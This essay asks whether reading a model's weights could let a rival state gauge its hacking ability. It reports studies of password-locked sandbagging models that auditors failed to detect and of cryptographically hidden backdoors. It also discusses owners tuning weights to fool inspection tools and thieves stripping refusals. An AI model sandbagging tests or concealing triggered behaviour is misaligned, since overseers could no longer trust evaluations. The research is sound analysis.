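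Che and colleagues also found that tampering helps to predict the effect of untried prompts. Models that were more vulnerable to fine-tuning also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt-based attacks, and fine-tuning usually recovered more. A tester could therefore use the fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of what a clever prompt might achieve, though the estimate can be too low. On the original Llama model, the best prompt-based attack reached 75 per cent and the best tampering attack 71. All of these tests used multiple-choice biology questions, and recovering a fact is easier than recovering the ability to carry out a long attack.

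### Models made to underperform

A model sandbags if it performs below its ability on a test, whether on its own or because its developer designed it to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether auditors could detect this. One team prepared five models for another team to audit, two of which underperformed on certain tests. A secret password restored those two models' full performance, which showed that they still had the ability. The first team also gave models harmless quirks, such as switching languages, to confuse the auditors.

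The auditors had full access to the weights but did not know how the other team had trained the models. In the first phase, they spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly labelling all three honest ones as sandbagging. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

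Probes of the activations did better than reading transcripts. They correctly pointed to deception in one of the sandbagging models across many tests, but some of the harmless quirks also triggered them. After the contest, the two teams tried sparse autoencoders and other methods. Some looked promising, but everyone knew the answers by then, so the results are weak evidence that the auditors could have won with these methods.

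Training worked much better for restoring hidden ability than for detecting that a model was hiding it. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question brought both sandbagging models back to full performance. One example could hardly have taught them the subject, so they must already have had the ability. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, perhaps by showing them what kind of answer the test required, so the auditors could not treat every improvement as proof of sandbagging.

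This is more encouraging for a rival state than the auditors' score suggests, because the rival only needs to know how well the model can do, not whether the owner made it underperform. It can train the model and use the higher score.

However, the example had to come from a task where the models were holding back. Training on other tasks did not restore the hidden performance, and neither did training the models not to refuse. A rival that fine-tuned a stolen model on short hacking puzzles might therefore fail to restore an ability that the owner had concealed only on long network attacks. The rival would need a record of a successful long attack. A state with experienced hackers could probably produce one, though this would take far more work than answering one benchmark question.

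Taylor and colleagues warn against relying too much on the success of training. Their study used only ten models, including those from a practice round, and one team of auditors, and its tests had clear correct answers. Models with a password may also be easier to restore than models that deliberately underperform without being trained to. But the set-up resembles accidental underperformance less than it resembles a developer trying to fool inspectors, which is the case a rival has most reason to worry about.

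### Backdoors that cryptography protects

If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, some hidden behaviour could not be found however patiently someone searched for it. Two papers have shown this for backdoors, which change what a model does when the input contains a particular trigger.

The first is *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues. A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no efficient procedure *D* can tell an honest model from a backdoored one noticeably better than by guessing:

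|Pr[*D*(honest) = 1] − Pr[*D*(backdoored) = 1]| is negligible.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" has one result for inspectors who can only query the model and another for inspectors who have all its weights. The first applies to any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which let the holder of a secret key prove that they sent a message. Under this assumption, an inspector limited to queries cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model behaves differently from the original.

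The second result covers much simpler networks, whose first layer is random and never trained. For one type, the proof assumes that continuous learning with errors, the problem of detecting a hidden direction in noisy data, is hard. Its difficulty rests on that of lattice problems, which some newer encryption standards also use. For another type, a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the proof assumes that it is hard to detect a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of random data. Under these assumptions, an inspector with every weight and all the training data could not detect the backdoor in a feasible time. A detector that looks for unusual patterns, as Kabra and colleagues' reader does, would do no better than guessing on these networks.

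The second result does not cover transformers, the architecture that frontier models use. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) shows, using small transformers, that a transformer can contain a backdoor whose trigger an inspector cannot feasibly find, even with full access to the weights. The guarantee depends on the security of the cryptographic functions built into the network. The paper does not claim that the backdoor is fully undetectable, so an inspector might notice a strange component without being able to trigger it or learn what it does.

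Both papers show that such a backdoor is possible, but they do not estimate how common it is, and neither found one in a released model. The assumptions they rely on are unproven, although cryptographers have tried hard to break similar ones. Ordinary training is extremely unlikely to produce such a backdoor by accident, so an owner would have to build it on purpose.

The behaviour in these papers was also far simpler than a hacking operation. If a model's hacking ability comes largely from the same machinery as its programming ability, an owner could not easily hide it behind a trigger without also making the model worse at programming. A cryptographic trigger might block access to the ability but leave it in ordinary weights, and fine-tuning might then restore it without the trigger. No published experiment settles whether fine-tuning would do this in a frontier model.

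If the assumptions hold, no efficient procedure can find every backdoor in every network, however good interpretability becomes. Inspectors might still find a method that works on models whose owners have not hidden backdoors in this way.

### Is it the right file, and is the owner bluffing?

An inspector who understood a weights file perfectly could still misjudge the owner's capability, because the owner may use a different model. An owner who chooses what to show can offer a version without the latest training in hacking, or an older checkpoint, which may be noticeably weaker, as with Mythos Preview.

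An inspector can easily check that two files are identical by comparing their cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short number that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one weight almost certainly changes the hash. If the owner publishes a hash and later shows the inspector a file that matches it, the inspector knows that nobody has altered the file in between. But the hash cannot show which file the owner's military or intelligence service loads onto its own computers.

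If the owner also offers the model as an online service, the inspector can send the same prompts to the service and to the file, and compare the next-token probabilities. A close match over many prompts would be good evidence that the service was running that file at the time. But the owner could switch the service to another model the next day, or keep a stronger model elsewhere for operations. A thief who copies the weights from a computer the owner is using in an operation has better evidence of which model the owner uses for operations than an invited inspector does, though this evidence also goes out of date.

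Some owners might want to exaggerate a model's ability rather than hide it. A state might do this to deter an attack or strengthen its position in negotiations, and a company might do it to attract customers. Size is one of the few things an inspector can read from a weights file, so an owner could make the file look more impressive by adding billions of weights that the model rarely uses, without improving the model.

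A staged demonstration can mislead too. The owner might have trained the model on the exact target used in the demonstration, or put most of the attack in the scaffold. A rival can rule out these tricks by running the weights on its own computers, with its own scaffold, against a network the owner has never seen. An owner who exaggerates the model's ability therefore has good reason to refuse this test and offer only the weights for inspection, while one who is hiding an ability might accept the test and hope the model fails.

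### Proving an ability and proving its absence

If the model breaks into the rival's own test network under those conditions, the rival knows that these weights can do it with that set-up. No later discovery about sandbagging, backdoors or poor elicitation can change this. But one success is weak evidence of how reliable the model is. If it succeeds once in ten attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 0.3 to 45 per cent.

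Failure leaves far more open. If a model fails in all of *n* independent attempts, the rival can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The limit is 26 per cent for ten attempts and 3 per cent for a hundred. A 3 per cent rate could still be dangerous, since an attacker making 50 independent attempts would have a 78 per cent chance of at least one success. The limit applies only to the prompt, scaffold, token budget and target in the test, and it assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in an operation. A sandbagging model breaks that assumption, and more attempts with the same set-up would make the rival more confident in the wrong answer.

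Inspection cannot yet fill this gap. In trivial cases, such as a small network that can only output moves in Pong, it can show that an ability is absent. But a language model can output any text, including any exploit, so its output format does not rule out an offensive cyber ability. Failing to find security concepts among a large model's features is only weak evidence that the ability is absent.

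Knowing that the owner left relevant material out of training would help the rival more, if the rival could verify it and the owner had left out enough. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half before training gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a generally similar model trained without that cut.

After many failures, a rival can truthfully report what it tried. For example, it might report that it removed the model's refusals, fine-tuned it on records of successful attacks, and ran it 100 times with 100 million tokens per attempt without getting past the eighteenth step. A careful official would treat this as the best result anyone has obtained so far and ask for new tests when a better scaffold appeared.

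## Could better interpretability make the weights informative to a rival state?

If better interpretability let an expert accurately estimate from a weight file how often the model would break into a well-defended network, a state could let a rival read its file to prove its strength. But it would also be giving the rival the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on protecting AI systems, points out that whoever obtains the weights can reproduce the model's capabilities without doing the research behind them, and can remove its safeguards with relatively few fine-tuning examples.

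The owner could not take the model back afterwards, because the return of the disk would not rule out copies. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes verifying that weights have been deleted as an unsolved problem.

### What the file gives away

A rival would not need much equipment to use the model. A model the size of Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion weights, which take up 1.05 terabytes at one byte each. One server can hold eight accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, and if each has 141 gigabytes of memory, the server has 1.128 terabytes. That leaves 78 gigabytes for activations and for the text the model is working on. This is tight for long operations, so the rival might add a second server or round the weights to four bits, which would halve the space they need. The fewest tokens any model has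 needed to complete AISI's 32-step attack is 30 million, which would take about a week at 50 tokens a second.

The rival would still lack the owner's scaffold, experienced operators, existing access to other networks and stock of undisclosed vulnerabilities. Operators matter for older weapons too. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, cites an American admiral's observation that only an expert user can get the full value out of a fighting machine. Holmes adds that a weapon kept so secret that nobody can practise with it is likely to underperform.

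A rival state that could interpret the weights perfectly would learn what the model could contribute to an attack, but not whether the owner's operators already had access to the networks of the rival's power company.

### Concealing and revealing

Political scientists have studied similar problems with other secret weapons. Green and Long (2017) observe in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that a new tank or missile still works after an opponent learns about it, but some capabilities may fail once the opponent knows how they work. In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring told the Soviets, the Americans needed years to recover some of the ability.

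If the owner of such a capability says nothing about it, the capability deters nobody. If the owner claims to have it without proof, a rival may not believe the claim. If the owner proves the claim, the rival may learn enough to develop a countermeasure.

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that revealing offensive cyber capabilities can benefit a state during a long peacetime competition, although most earlier research concluded that states have little reason to reveal them. A state is more likely to reveal a capability if others could duplicate it anyway and if the adversary would struggle to counter it.

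A hacking model fits both conditions fairly well. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was very close to an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview at hacking, so the ability was not unique for long. A rival can repair the flaws it knows about, but the model may find others. By this reasoning, an owner should sometimes be willing to let rivals know how good its model is.

However, the main danger in Green and Long's examples is that an adversary neutralises the capability. A Soviet admiral who learned how the Americans tracked his submarines did not acquire an American submarine, whereas an adversary who obtains a weight file can also use the model. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discussed the risk of technology spreading in *Correspondence*, an exchange about Green and Long's article, and handing over weights is an extreme case of that risk.

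The owner therefore needs evidence of the capability that it can share without handing over the capability itself. Holmes suggests that a state could disclose enough about an anti-ship missile to convince others that the missile can hit ships from a certain distance, while hiding the technical data. According to Green and Long, the United States did something similar in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets know that its stealth aircraft worked but misled them about how. The owner of a model could give a public demonstration, let the rival send the model a restricted set of queries, or provide a trustworthy report on the model's internals.

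Even a perfect interpretability report would do only part of what a show of strength must do. Martin Libicki, a RAND Corporation researcher, studied such displays for the US Department of Defense. According to ClearanceJobs' *Hacking for changing could revealing cyber capabilities prevent cyber war* (2013), he wrote that a display should declare a capability, suggest that the state might use it in particular circumstances and indicate that it would really hurt. Reading the weights would mainly help with declaring a capability. It might also give some evidence of reliability, which a single successful demonstration cannot. *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence* (Libicki, 2018) lists more reliable cyberattacks among the investments the United States could make to strengthen deterrence.

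### Why a missile is easier to inspect

Physics limits what a missile can do, and some of those limits follow from features an inspector can see. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, the greatest speed a single-stage rocket can reach is

Δ*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁),

where *u* is the speed of its exhaust, *m*₀ is its mass with full tanks and *m*₁ is its mass with empty ones. Suppose the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres a second. If the full missile weighs three times as much as the empty one, it can reach about 3.3 kilometres a second and travel roughly 1,100 kilometres. If it weighs ten times as much, it can reach 6.9 kilometres a second, which is close to what an intercontinental missile needs. An inspector who measures the outside of a missile can estimate how much fuel could fit inside and so put a limit on its range, and does not take a missile home afterwards.

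Outward features can still mislead. Holmes recounts the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships looked more formidable than American ones because they carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck, while American ships had better missiles hidden inside their hulls. But a ship's size still limits how many missiles it can carry.

A government cannot calculate a model's hacking ability from the size of its weight file. More weights allow a network to compute more complicated functions, but a newer model can outperform a much larger old one. A government could safely conclude that a network with 17,000 weights will not take over a company's computers, but size gives no useful upper limit on the hacking ability of a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

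### What a useful reading would have to do

An inspector's reading of the weights would have to meet six conditions before a cautious government could rely on it.

Better interpretability would have to work on a frontier model. Language models have so far read only tiny networks from their weights alone. Research that also uses activations has gone further. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes a 15 October essay in which Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire revisited GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of them. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points, but the result also depends on what he and his tools count as a main meaning. If he is right, about 92,000 neurons in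 this small model still have no single main meaning, and frontier models have millions of neurons.

The reading would also have to measure how good the model is at hacking, not just detect that it knows about the subject. An experiment by Goworek and colleagues suggests why this may be hard. Astra can write the weights of a network that plays Breakout well, because it can first work out a strategy as a set of rules. When they asked it to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, the networks it wrote averaged 50 per cent accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82 per cent, and ordinary training gave 97. Nobody knows how to write down everything a trained network uses to recognise a 9. An expert hacker's sense of where to look for a flaw is probably more like recognising a digit than like playing Breakout. But reading weights may be easier than writing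 them. GPT-5.6 Sol could not write a strong Breakout network, but it translated Astra's into an equivalent program.

To show that an interpretability tool can measure hacking ability from a model's weights, researchers could test whether it predicts the success rates of unfamiliar models on a cyber range better than a simple estimate from their programming scores does. No one has published such a test on frontier models.

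To reassure a rival, an interpretation of the weights would have to support the claim that an ability is absent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects to Cammarata's essay on this point. He suggests that a neuron that recognises pointed objects could also play a part in a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron that represents socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and far more groups of three or four. A list of what each neuron mainly does therefore cannot prove that the network has no further ability. Proving that would require an argument that covers all the combinations without checking each one.

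An owner who expects an inspection can prepare the weights for it, so the rival's interpretability tool would have to be hard to fool. The owner could use cryptography to hide a backdoor, but if it has the same tool, it may be easier to test its own model and adjust the weights until the results are reassuring. Malware writers do much the same when they check their software against antivirus programs before releasing it. The rival would therefore want to keep its tool secret.

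The reading would also have to cover operations against real targets as they are now. Holmes quotes the Pentagon's definition of a capability as the ability to complete a task under specified conditions and to a specified level of performance. The conditions of a cyberattack are not in the weights, and they change whenever a defender installs an update. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that even if inspectors can verify that a model's test score is below some limit, somebody still has to show that the limit addresses the danger. The reading could be useful without giving an overall success rate. If it showed that a model was much better at exploiting memory errors than at abusing badly configured accounts, for example, a defender would know what to repair first.

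Finally, both states would have to trust the tool. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a survey of the field for general readers, reports that teams mapping the features of the same AI got different results. A feature labelled "God" could respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. If experts from two rival states produced maps that disagreed this much, each side would suspect the other of cheating. They could agree on one tool and examine it together, but then the state that owned the model would have a copy of the tool and could practise fooling it.

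Present methods meet none of these conditions. Money and computing power may be enough to make the weights of frontier models readable in some form. Proving that weights prepared by a hostile owner lack an ability looks much harder, and is probably impossible for some networks. But a rival does not always need every condition to be met. For instance, a spy who steals the file has less reason to worry that the owner prepared it for inspection.

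### A thief without enough computers

A rival might steal a model's weights but lack the chips to use them fully. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a thief still has to pay to run the model. If models come to need much more computing power per task, running a stolen one at the scale of today's leading services would cost far more than training it did.

Ord gives a rough rule for comparing the two kinds of computing:

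effective computing = training computing + 0.7 × computing per task,

with every term in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A rival that can spend only a hundredth as much on each task as the owner loses 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 orders of magnitude. In effect, it has stolen a model trained with about 25 times less computing. Ord warns against relying too heavily on such formulas, since some tasks benefit much more than others from extra computing. But the rule agrees with AISI's tests in one respect, because the length of hacking task that the best models could complete fell steeply when they had fewer tokens.

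A rival with just an ordinary computer and a fast disk could run only short tests of the model. If the model has 52 billion active weights at one byte each, the computer must read 52 gigabytes for every token. A disk that reads 7 gigabytes a second would take over seven seconds to do this, so a run of 30 million tokens would take about seven years. Software that processes many input tokens together could shorten this considerably, but not enough to make long tests practical.

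An accurate static reading would be very valuable to this rival, but the rival would probably struggle to get one. The best tools for reading weights today are large models that also need expensive chips. The rival could send the weights to an American company's model through its online service, but that would give the company evidence of the theft, and reading a frontier model's weights this way would cost millions of dollars. A server with eight accelerators would be much cheaper, and a state able to steal a frontier model could almost certainly find one.

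More plausibly, the rival has enough chips for some tests but far fewer than the owner. It can then run the model on a small token budget but wants to know what the owner could do with a large one. If the model fails every attempt at 5 million tokens, it may lack a skill the attack requires, or it may be making steady progress and only need more tokens. An interpretability tool that could distinguish these cases from the activations in a short run would give the rival a better estimate of what the owner could do. This seems more realistic than reading hacking ability from the weights alone, because the rival could check the tool on models whose behaviour at large budgets it already knew.

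### An inspector who may look but not copy

Two states might agree to let each other examine their models without taking them away. In a working paper based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues describe how the states could build small computing clusters that both could physically guard, and analyse the models there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses keeping a model's weights in a few places, with security that another party could check. It warns that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years.

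The states could also limit how much information leaves the cluster. A one-megabyte report is about a millionth the size of a 1.05-terabyte weights file, so an inspector could not smuggle the weights out in it. But a megabyte could easily hold dozens of working exploits, so the owner would still want to control what the report contained.

A cluster that can do calculations on the weights can usually also run the model, so the inspector could test it instead, though both sides might be reluctant. Realistic tests could produce attacks on widely used software, which the owner would want to keep secret. The inspector would want to test the model on copies of its own country's networks, and the owner might learn those networks' weaknesses. Reading the weights would avoid both problems if it produced only an estimate of the model's success rate.

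Better interpretability could also help an inspector who suspected that the model was performing below its ability on tests. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model cannot detect an inspection of its weights if the inspector does not run it.

A small calculation shows how much this might help. Suppose the inspector initially thinks a model is equally likely to be capable or incapable of a certain attack. A capable model succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts and an incapable one never does. The inspector also has a mediocre reader that is right about 80 per cent of capable models and 60 per cent of incapable ones. In the last three rows of the table, the inspector believes a capable model has a one-in-five chance of deliberately failing every test.

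| What the inspector has found | Probability that the model is capable |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Reader says "incapable", no tests | 25% |
| Ten failed attempts, no suspicion of sandbagging | 3% |
| Ten failed attempts, possible sandbagging | 18% |
| The same, and reader says "incapable" | 7% |
| The same, and reader says "capable" | 31% |

Ten tests are much more informative than an interpretability tool if the model is not sandbagging. Once the inspector suspects sandbagging, more tests of the same kind cannot bring the probability that the model has offensive capability much below 17 per cent, but even a mediocre interpretability tool can. This calculation assumes that whatever makes the model fail the tests does not also distort the tool's results. That assumption would be false if the owner had prepared the weights to defeat both.

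The inspector would still have to establish that the owner was not using a different model elsewhere. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate task, which includes accounting for the use of known data centres and searching for hidden ones. Better interpretability would not help find a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues also expect that the technical safeguards they describe could be circumvented until much more research has been done.

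### An owner who publishes only findings

An owner could avoid the risks of inspection by keeping the weights private and publishing what its own researchers found in them. It might report that its model has thousands of features related to software flaws and well-developed circuits for combining those flaws into attacks.

The rival would then be relying on the owner's word, because it could not check whether the researchers had studied the model the owner uses or had left out less impressive findings. It would also have to consider why the owner was publishing the findings. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* notes that a state can reveal information to make competitors spend money on defences against a capability they only partly understand. A list of alarming features could serve this purpose, much as the missiles on the decks of Soviet warships impressed foreign observers.

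Better interpretability could make such findings a little more credible. If the owner also applied its method to an open model, the rival's scientists could repeat that work and check whether the method predicted the open model's hacking scores. They would still have to trust the owner's findings about the closed model. The owner could make much the same claim more simply by publishing the closed model's test results, which do not require a new scientific method to interpret.

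The rival might learn more from the people who did the research. An engineer who watched the model attack a test network, for example, could tell a foreign government more about the model's abilities than it could learn from today's interpretability methods. Baker and colleagues include whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work among their ways of verifying an agreement. They consider these methods the most readily available, although a determined state may be able to keep its staff silent.

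Published findings also carry some risk for the owner. A detailed account of how a model finds a particular kind of flaw could help competitors train their own models to do it, and defenders could use it to look for the same flaws.

### How soon could reading improve?

There are good reasons to expect progress. Language models became much better at reading small game networks between late 2025 and July 2026, and by September Astra could also write strong networks. Goworek and colleagues suspect that these gains came from further training of existing models. They found that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra divided twelve short texts into the same numbers of tokens, and that three successive versions of Claude Opus also matched one another. Developers often change how text is divided when they train a new model from scratch, so the matching counts are some evidence that they kept the same base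 models.

If the ability to read weights arose as a side effect of training on programming and other tasks, a developer might improve it quickly by training for it directly. But developers may already be doing this. Goworek and colleagues suspect, without direct evidence, that recent models were trained on tasks resembling interpretability research.

Interpretability methods produce more material than people can examine, and much of the inspection is repetitive. AI models could speed up this work even if they were no better at it than human experts, because a company could run thousands of them at once.

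In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set his company the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035). He hoped that such a scan would reveal a model's strengths and weaknesses as well as any tendency to deceive. That information is close to what a rival state would want.

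Anthropic has used interpretability to find the causes of some odd behaviour in its models before releasing them. But with 2027 close, its published methods still fall short of the goal of detecting most model problems by then, since the descriptions they produce contain many false claims. Even a method that met this goal would not be enough for a rival state, because it could detect problems such as a tendency to lie without measuring how well the model can carry out a cyberattack.

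Few other forecasts give dates. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a Federation of American Scientists policy paper, also mentions five to ten years, but it cites Amodei, so it is not independent support. Amodei knows the research well, though he also runs a company that invests in it and hopes to profit from it.

The size of the networks gives another rough estimate of how long this might take. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about 230,000 times larger than the text models in which language models found copying heads. If the largest readable network grew tenfold each year, it would reach DeepSeek-V4-Pro's size in a little over five years. Nobody has measured such a rate, and finding a copying head is much easier than estimating a skill. Frontier models will probably also be larger by then.

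Sceptics can point to the field's recent history. According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers were very hopeful in 2023, after methods for mapping features succeeded on artificially simple models. By 2024 and 2025 these methods were failing on real language models. The survey describes the field as exciting again, as it was in 2023. By Amodei's own account, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

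*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that interpretability is not a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, though its author once held the opposite view. The argument is about deception, and a rival could estimate hacking ability with less reliable methods, especially if it also had test results. But the rival would need high reliability before it could relax its defences on the basis of an analysis that found nothing dangerous. The Hindustan Times report on the MIT experiments also concludes that a comprehensive understanding of frontier models is a long way off.

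It therefore seems plausible that, within a few years, a tool that reads a model's weights will help people interpret its test results. It seems much less likely that a suspicious government will soon be able to do without the tests.

### Who would gain from better readers?

Better interpretability would help thieves as well as invited inspectors. Someone who steals weights without the code has to reconstruct the architecture, which can be difficult even with good documentation. *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* includes one contributor's recollection that getting Google's Gemma models to work properly took a fair amount of effort, even with a paper describing the design and a faulty implementation. Capable interpretability tools might help thieves work out the missing operations from patterns in the weights. They might also help thieves find and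 remove whatever makes a stolen model refuse requests or get stuck in loops.

Better interpretability could also expose secrets in the weights. If a state had trained its model on records of its own operations, someone with good interpretability tools might recover the techniques the state used or the vulnerabilities it had kept secret. Owners would then have to protect the weights for the intelligence they contain as well as for what the model can do, and would be even less willing to show them to anyone.

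The benefits would probably be unequal. In the tests by Goworek and colleagues, the models best at reading weights were Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both controlled by American companies. Open models did worse, although some were improving quickly. Kimi-K3.1-Pro named the right game about twice as often as its predecessor, Kimi-K3, an open Chinese model. But it recognised the shapes drawn by small image generators in only 4 of 9 trials, while Astra recognised them in all 9. Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.8-27B could not tell malicious adapters from harmless ones, a task on which Astra had some success.

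The strongest American models are closed, whereas DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of theirs. If interpretability tools could reveal offensive cyber capability from weights today, the United States could use them on Chinese models that anyone can download, while China would first have to steal the American weights, even if it built better tools of its own. A Chinese company that expected this might stop publishing its best models.
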